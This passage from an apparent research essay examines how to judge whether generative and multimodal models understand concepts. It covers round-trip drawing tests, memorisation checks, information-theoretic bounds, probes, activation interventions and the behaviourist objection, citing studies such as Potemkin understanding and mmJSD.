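Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, report a far larger gap. They gave seven unified models 2,164 questions and asked for each answer as ordinary text and as an image of white writing on a black background. A vision-language model graded the answers. The best correctness score was 84% for text and 1.2% for images.

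They attribute this to a failure to carry meaning from one modality to the other, but their control test casts doubt on that. When the models only had to copy a given answer into an image, the best correctness score was 11%, and six of the seven models scored below 4%. A model that fails at this copying would also fail to write out an answer it had worked out itself.

Jiang and colleagues point out that scores for copying and for answering hardly correlate, but little correlation is possible when nearly all the scores are close to zero. BAGEL's results support their view somewhat better. Its scores of 77% for text answers and 11% for copying would suggest about 9% for image answers, but it scored only 0.2%. In any case, the test measures lettering, so a model that drew a perfect dog when the answer was "dog" would fail.

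### Defining a concept without applying it

Language models show a similar split between defining a concept and using it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define and then use concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples of the same concepts. In one case, a model correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

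Their explanation applies equally to drawing. An exam can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and well-chosen questions rule those out. Someone who defines a rhyme scheme correctly can nearly always spot one. The same exam is valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's. When a person draws a good purple hippo, few misunderstandings remain plausible. A model that draws one may still misunderstand the concept in other ways. For example, it may get the appearance right without knowing what a hippo does or where it lives.

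### People who recognise a bicycle but can't draw one

Even people who can recognise an object can't always draw it correctly. Lawson (2006), in *The Science of Cycology*, asked people to add the missing parts to a sketch of a bicycle. Many made mistakes that would stop the bicycle from working, such as running the chain around both wheels, though presumably all of them could recognise a bicycle.

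People also made these mistakes when they only had to choose the right arrangement from several pictures, so poor drawing skills don't explain them. Cycling experts and people who could see a real bicycle during the test made fewer errors, but both groups still made some. Recognising a bicycle requires much less knowledge than drawing one that works. Choosing between nearly identical bicycles requires knowledge closer to what drawing requires, just as OpenCLIP's task became harder when the wrong image was nearly right. So although people were accurate on the hard pairs in West and colleagues' study, they don't always notice when a familiar object is subtly wrong.

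Long and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Developmental Changes in Children's Production and Recognition of Line Drawings of Visual Concepts*, ran something close to a round-trip test on children. At a museum, they collected more than 37,000 drawings of 48 categories from children aged two to ten, and used vision models to measure how recognisable each drawing's category was. Older children's drawings were more recognisable, and neither better pen control nor greater effort fully explained the improvement. Older children were also better at recognising other children's drawings.

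Children's drawing and recognition improve over the same years, which is some evidence that the two abilities share a source. But many unrelated abilities improve between the ages of two and ten, so this doesn't show that a child who draws rabbits well is especially good at recognising them.

The drawings that nobody could identify still contained information about the size of what the child meant to draw and whether it was a living thing. Round-trip accuracy would discard this information by counting each of these drawings as a complete failure. A tester can recover some of it by looking at which wrong labels the judge classifier gives. A generator whose failed zebras are classified as horses has probably learned more about zebras than one whose failed zebras are classified as teapots.

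### What one drawing is worth

A correct picture is stronger evidence that a model also has the other ability if the model draws correctly much more often with that ability than without it. On the world-knowledge questions, Emu3.5 drew the right picture 79% of the time when it could answer in words and 27% of the time when it couldn't, a ratio of about three. For BAGEL the figures were 59% and 53%, a ratio of 1.1.

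Emu3.5 drew the wrong picture 21% of the time when it could answer in words and 73% of the time when it couldn't, so a wrong picture is evidence that it doesn't know the answer. For BAGEL the rates were 41% and 47%, so a wrong picture is much weaker evidence.

A successful drawing shows that the model connects the name with a suitable appearance under the conditions of the test. If it is a diffusion model, its noise predictions will probably also distinguish that label from others, at least on images like those it generates. The model may still be unable to explain the concept or reason about it, and for several of the models tested, success at drawing barely helps to predict whether it can.

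A failed drawing is usually weaker evidence, because the fault may lie in the sampling method, the connection to the image generator or the difficulty of the drawing itself. The failure is more informative if the model keeps failing with different wording and settings, and also fails to pick the right picture from similar ones. Before using drawings in place of other tests of understanding, a tester should measure these ratios for the model on concepts where both kinds of test are possible.

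## What the score says about the model's internal representation

A model that reliably draws a dog on request must contain something that connects the word with the picture. Inferring understanding from the drawing requires assuming that this connection is a representation of the concept. High accuracy does not guarantee this, because the connection could instead be a store of examples or a superficial cue.

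### How much information gets through

Write Y for the requested label, Z for the model's internal state, X for the image and Ŷ for the judge's label. Each depends only on the one before it:

Y → Z → X → Ŷ

Information about the label can disappear along this chain, but no later step can restore it. Whatever the judge recovers must therefore have been in the image, and in the internal state before that. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns accuracy into a minimum number of bits. For K equally frequent labels and an error rate e,

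I(Y; X) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

Here I(Y; X) is the information that the images carry about the label. The term h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the judge is right. The last term allows for uncertainty about which other label is correct when the judge is wrong. Identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. At 90% accuracy, the two subtracted terms are 0.47 and 0.32, so the images carry at least 2.54 bits. This minimum rises to 3.03 bits at 97% accuracy and falls to 0.74 bits at 50%.

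The bound holds for any judge, because no judge can recover information that the image lacks. It also holds whatever form the information takes, so a printed word or an invisible mark counts as much as a drawing. But a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. A generator that draws a one for "zero", a two for "one" and so on scores 0%, even though its images carry all 3.32 bits.

The main limitation is that the request already contains the 3.32 bits. High accuracy shows that the model preserved them in the image. Four on-off switches inside the network could carry them, since they have 16 possible settings, and the bound doesn't show how the model turns those settings into the shape of a seven.

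### A lookup table that passes

A generator that stores one picture per label fails if the tester checks how much its pictures vary. A generator could instead store every training image and return a random one with the requested label. Its pictures would be as recognisable and varied as real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that it would also get the same Classification Accuracy Score as the real data, and that the Inception Score and FID have the same weakness.

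Testers usually detect memorisation by testing on new data. They can show a classifier new photographs, but the input to a round-trip test is a label, such as "seven", that the model already saw in training.

There is some indirect evidence that generators don't memorize their whole training set. A generator that copied all of ImageNet would have matched the score for real photographs, but BigGAN-deep scored far lower. A network with 100 million four-byte weights also takes up only 0.4 gigabytes, too little to hold ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, which take up 12.8 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. But it could hold 40 photographs for each of the 1,000 categories if it used its weights for nothing else, and that would be plenty for a round-trip test.

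Ravuri and Vinyals also trained classifiers on real and generated images together. Exact copies of the training images should make little difference to accuracy, since they add nothing new. Adding BigGAN-deep images of low diversity raised top-5 accuracy by 0.2%, and every other set of generated images lowered it. The drops suggest that those images were not simply copies, but generated images can differ from the training data because of the generator's mistakes as well as because it has generalised.

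A more direct check measures how close each generated image x is to its nearest training image:

d(x) = the minimum, over training images xᵢ, of ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

where φ turns an image into a vector. The tester calculates the same distance for real photographs that were not in the training set. If the generated images are much closer to the training set than those photographs are, the model is probably copying. The smallest distances deserve a separate look, because a model that copies 1% of the time will have a nearly normal average.

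Whether an image counts as new depends on φ. If φ is the list of pixels, a mirror image of a training photograph counts as new. If φ is a network that summarises content, two different photographs of labradors on lawns may count as near-duplicates.

Held-out combinations of attributes are a harder test for a lookup table, because it has no complete picture to return. But a table of parts could pass. For Vedantam and colleagues' digit experiment, a simple program could store cut-out examples of the ten digits, plus rules for location, orientation and size. It would draw all the unseen combinations correctly, and many of its pictures would be far from any training image. Its treatment of size would be general, because one rule resizes every digit, but its "seven" would still be only a set of stored examples. Success on new combinations is therefore good evidence that a model handles the attributes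 separately, but weaker evidence about how it represents each one.

### Where probes and pictures disagree

Researchers often treat coherence as evidence about the latent space. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multimodal Latent Generative Models with Energy-Based Prior*, replace the usual bell-shaped prior with a more flexible, learned one, and take better coherence as a sign that it captures what the modalities share. They may be right, but a prior that simply puts less probability on the gaps between the regions for different digits would also raise joint coherence, even if those regions didn't change.

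A probe provides a second check because it predicts the label from the same latent vector that the decoder turns into an image. A large difference between the probe's accuracy and the round-trip score therefore needs explaining. *Multimodal Generative Learning Utilizing Jensen-Shannon-Divergence* (Sutter, Daunhawer and Vogt, 2020) reports both for handwritten digits, house numbers and digit names. It tests its own model, mmJSD, and two earlier ones, each with and without separate latent dimensions for details that belong to only one modality. The table shows the results when the models started from the digit's name. The first three columns of results give the percentage of correct digits, and the last measures how plausible the house numbers look as images, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

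| Model | Probe on the text's latent vector | Handwritten digit from text | House number from text | Image quality of the house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 58 | 14 | 30 | 34 |
| MMVAE | 99 | 99 | 30 | 0.6 |
| mmJSD | 99 | 99 | 36 | 1 |
| MVAE, separate dimensions | 78 | 17 | 37 | 33 |
| MMVAE, separate dimensions | 99 | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| mmJSD, separate dimensions | 99 | 97 | 93 | 22 |

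In the basic version of mmJSD, the latent vector contains the digit. The probe identifies it correctly 99% of the time, and the decoder for handwritten digits draws it just as reliably, but the decoder for house numbers succeeds only 36% of the time. Adding the separate dimensions raises the house-number score to 93%, while the probe's accuracy stays the same. The problem lay in drawing house numbers, but a tester who saw only the 36% might have concluded that the model hadn't learned the digits.

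The decoder for house numbers has no separate source for details such as colour and typeface, so it probably produces a blurred average, which would explain the very low image quality.

MVAE's score of 30% has a different cause. Its house numbers look far more plausible, but they usually show the wrong digit. When MVAE receives a handwritten digit as well as the name, it draws the right house number 86% of the time, so its decoder can produce the correct digit. The problem is the latent vectors that come from text alone, since even the probe classifies only 58% of them correctly. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training MVAE's encoders for single modalities.

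Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide an even clearer case in *Multimodal Variational Autoencoder*. Their WB-VAE combines the encoders' distributions by averaging their means and standard deviations. On the same three kinds of data, WB-VAE and MMVAE had the same average probe accuracy (89%), but average coherence was 41% for WB-VAE and 68% for MMVAE. When WB-VAE started from text, the probe identified practically every digit, yet the model drew the right handwritten digit only 51% of the time. MWB-VAE, a variant that also combines the results for different subsets of modalities, drew the right one practically every time. Both models still did badly at drawing house numbers from text (39% and 35%).

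A simplified example suggests why. Suppose the encoders place a seven at 6 for text, 3 for handwriting and 0 for house numbers. The average is 3, so the decoders learn that 3 means seven. Given only the text, the model passes 6 to the decoders, which may never have learned to interpret it. A probe trained on text encodings can still learn that 6 means seven. So the model can encode the digit consistently in a way that its own decoders can't use.

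The opposite disagreement occurred when Daunhawer and colleagues shrank the digits and moved them around. Linear probes did much worse, although the models could usually still reconstruct a digit. The researchers point out that the latent vector may well contain the digit in a form that a linear classifier can't read. For example, a model could encode a cat as two numbers with the same sign and a dog as two numbers with opposite signs. No straight line separates the cats from the dogs, but a decoder with several layers could easily tell them apart.

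### What the probe itself contributes

A probe can also score high because the label is easy to recover from the input itself. The text "seven" contains the label, so 99% accuracy on text encodings shows mainly that the encoder preserved the word. Even for handwritten digits, a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92% right. The 82% that Sutter and colleagues' probe achieved on mmJSD's encodings of house numbers is better evidence that the model made the digits easier to classify, because a linear classifier does much worse on the raw pixels of those images.

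A probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this with a language model. Probes were trained on a real task, naming each word's part of speech, and on a control task that gave every word an arbitrary label. Nothing in the language model could correspond to the arbitrary labels, so a probe had to learn them itself. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both scored about 97% on the real task. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71%, but the probe with a hidden layer scored about 93%, so its success on the real task was poor evidence about the language model.

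For an image generator, the tester can run the same probe on raw inputs and on an untrained copy of the network. Limiting the probe's training data also helps, because it gives the probe less opportunity to learn a complicated rule. Daunhawer and colleagues used only 500 examples. But these precautions can't show that the generator uses the information the probe finds, because that information could remain in the network without affecting the picture.

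### Changing the internal state

An intervention tests whether the information matters. The tester first estimates an internal direction for a concept, for example by subtracting the network's average activations for pictures without it from the average for pictures with it. If the result is v, the tester changes the activations h during generation to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and keeps the request and the random starting point the same. If v stands for "small", the object should shrink while its colour and shape stay as they were. A random direction of the same length should not have this effect.

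In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to read from Stable Diffusion's activations which parts of a picture belonged to the main object and how far away each part was. The model had learned from flat images and captions, without depth measurements. The probes worked early in image generation, when a person would still see mostly noise. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe indicated a different layout, such as the main object in another place. The finished images tended to follow the new layout, so the model was using the information.

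*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The active features predicted the final composition well before the first generation step was complete. Interventions could change the composition in the early steps and the style in the middle steps, but only small details of texture at the end. So an intervention at the wrong step may fail even if the model represents the concept.

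In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) blocked such features for a chosen object or style, which largely stopped the model from producing it while other content mostly survived. Adding a feature tests whether it is enough to produce the content, and blocking it tests whether it is necessary. Neither experiment establishes that the feature represents the whole concept, because a feature that researchers label "dog" might stand for fur, or for animals on grass.

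A lookup table would also respond to interventions, because changing its index from 7 to 8 changes the picture. But if the index numbers are arbitrary, the change that turns a large red circle into a small one will have an unrelated effect on a large blue triangle. A single direction that shrinks every shape, including shapes the model has never seen small, is strong evidence that the model represents size separately. Small interventions with gradual effects are more convincing than large ones, which can push the activations into states that never occur in normal use.

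### Abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal

Interventions also affect how we should interpret low scores. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park and colleagues (2024) followed diffusion models through training on simple shapes and tested them on a combination of attributes missing from the training data. At a certain point in training, changing a model's internal state produced the right combination, but an ordinary request didn't until later. They conclude that the model first learns to control the attributes and then learns to connect requests with that ability.

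The model would fail a round-trip test between those two points. The failure would show that it can't draw the combination on request, but not that it has no way of producing it. Bach and colleagues' digit model was similar, since it could draw the right digits without further training.

A tester with enough freedom to search through internal states could make a good decoder produce almost any picture. The concept would then have come from the search, and the tester could wrongly credit the model with a hidden ability. A safer test is to work out the direction for "small" from familiar shapes and apply it unchanged to an unfamiliar one. If the new shape shrinks, the ability to shrink it must come from the model.

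### One concept or several?

A model that represents "dog" when it draws may use a different representation when it reads or looks at photographs. *Unity by Diversity* (Sutter, Meng et al., 2024) illustrates this with brain recordings from five rats that had smelled four odours, treating each rat as a separate modality. When the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each rat, the latent vectors separated the odours for some rats, but the arrangement for one rat was unrelated to the arrangement for another. A probe trained on one of those rats could work on that rat and fail on the rest.

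Their own model is trained to give matching items similar encodings. During training, each decoder received only encodings from its own modality, yet the model could still generate one modality coherently from another. They call this "especially surprising". It is better evidence of a common code than coherence in a model like MMVAE, whose training includes that kind of translation. But because the training encouraged similar encodings, the result doesn't show that models develop a common code without such encouragement.

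In *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concepts in commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, without access to the models' internal states. They took drawings of 20 things, such as a house, a cat and a sword, from a large collection of quick human sketches. The models received each drawing either as an image or as a list of line coordinates. An algorithm simplified the drawings step by step, reducing one car from 48 line segments to seven.

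For each concept and each form of presentation, the researchers looked for the simplest drawing that a model could still recognise reliably:

teaching size = the smallest number of segments in any drawing that the model names correctly in at least a share ρ of N trials

The models generally needed fewer segments and were more accurate when given images than when given coordinates, but the order of difficulty among concepts was usually similar. If a house needed fewer segments than a cat as an image, it tended to need fewer as coordinates too. This remained true when the researchers accounted for a model being more likely to guess a common thing, such as a house, than a rarer one, such as an envelope.

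Freitas and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may connect images and coordinates closely in their latent space, or some concepts may simply be easier to draw in either form. The second seems enough to account for the result. Six lines can make a recognisable house, so an image system and an unrelated coordinate system would probably both draw a house better than a cat. Comparing one model's image results with another model's coordinate results would help distinguish the explanations. If the rankings of concepts agree as well between models as within one, the agreement is no evidence of a shared representation.

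### The behaviourist reply

A behaviourist might object that we don't need to examine a model's internal representation to find out whether it has a concept. On this view, having a concept means using it reliably across enough tasks, for a model as much as for a child. The behaviourist would say that a child has the concept of a dog if she can draw dogs, point them out, tell them from wolves and explain why a toy dog doesn't need feeding.

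The standard objection uses a larger version of the lookup table. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but only by looking up answers its programmers had worked out. If that machine isn't intelligent, then behaviour alone can't show that something is intelligent, and how it produces the behaviour also matters.

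A behaviourist can answer that nobody could build such a machine. With 20 attributes of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ possible descriptions of a picture, far too many to store a picture for each. In practice, a system that copes with requests nobody could have anticipated must have some general method. This is a good answer, but it depends on the range of the tests. A round trip with ten labels requires only ten pictures, so passing it is almost no evidence of a general method. The models that draw the right picture and then fail the same question in words also do badly by the behaviourist's standard.

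A behaviourist can also use internal evidence, because it can help predict behaviour. If one model draws sevens from cut-outs and another has learned how the strokes fit together, both may pass every test so far, but they will probably perform differently when asked for a seven made of bent wire. Probes and interventions can help predict which model will fail.
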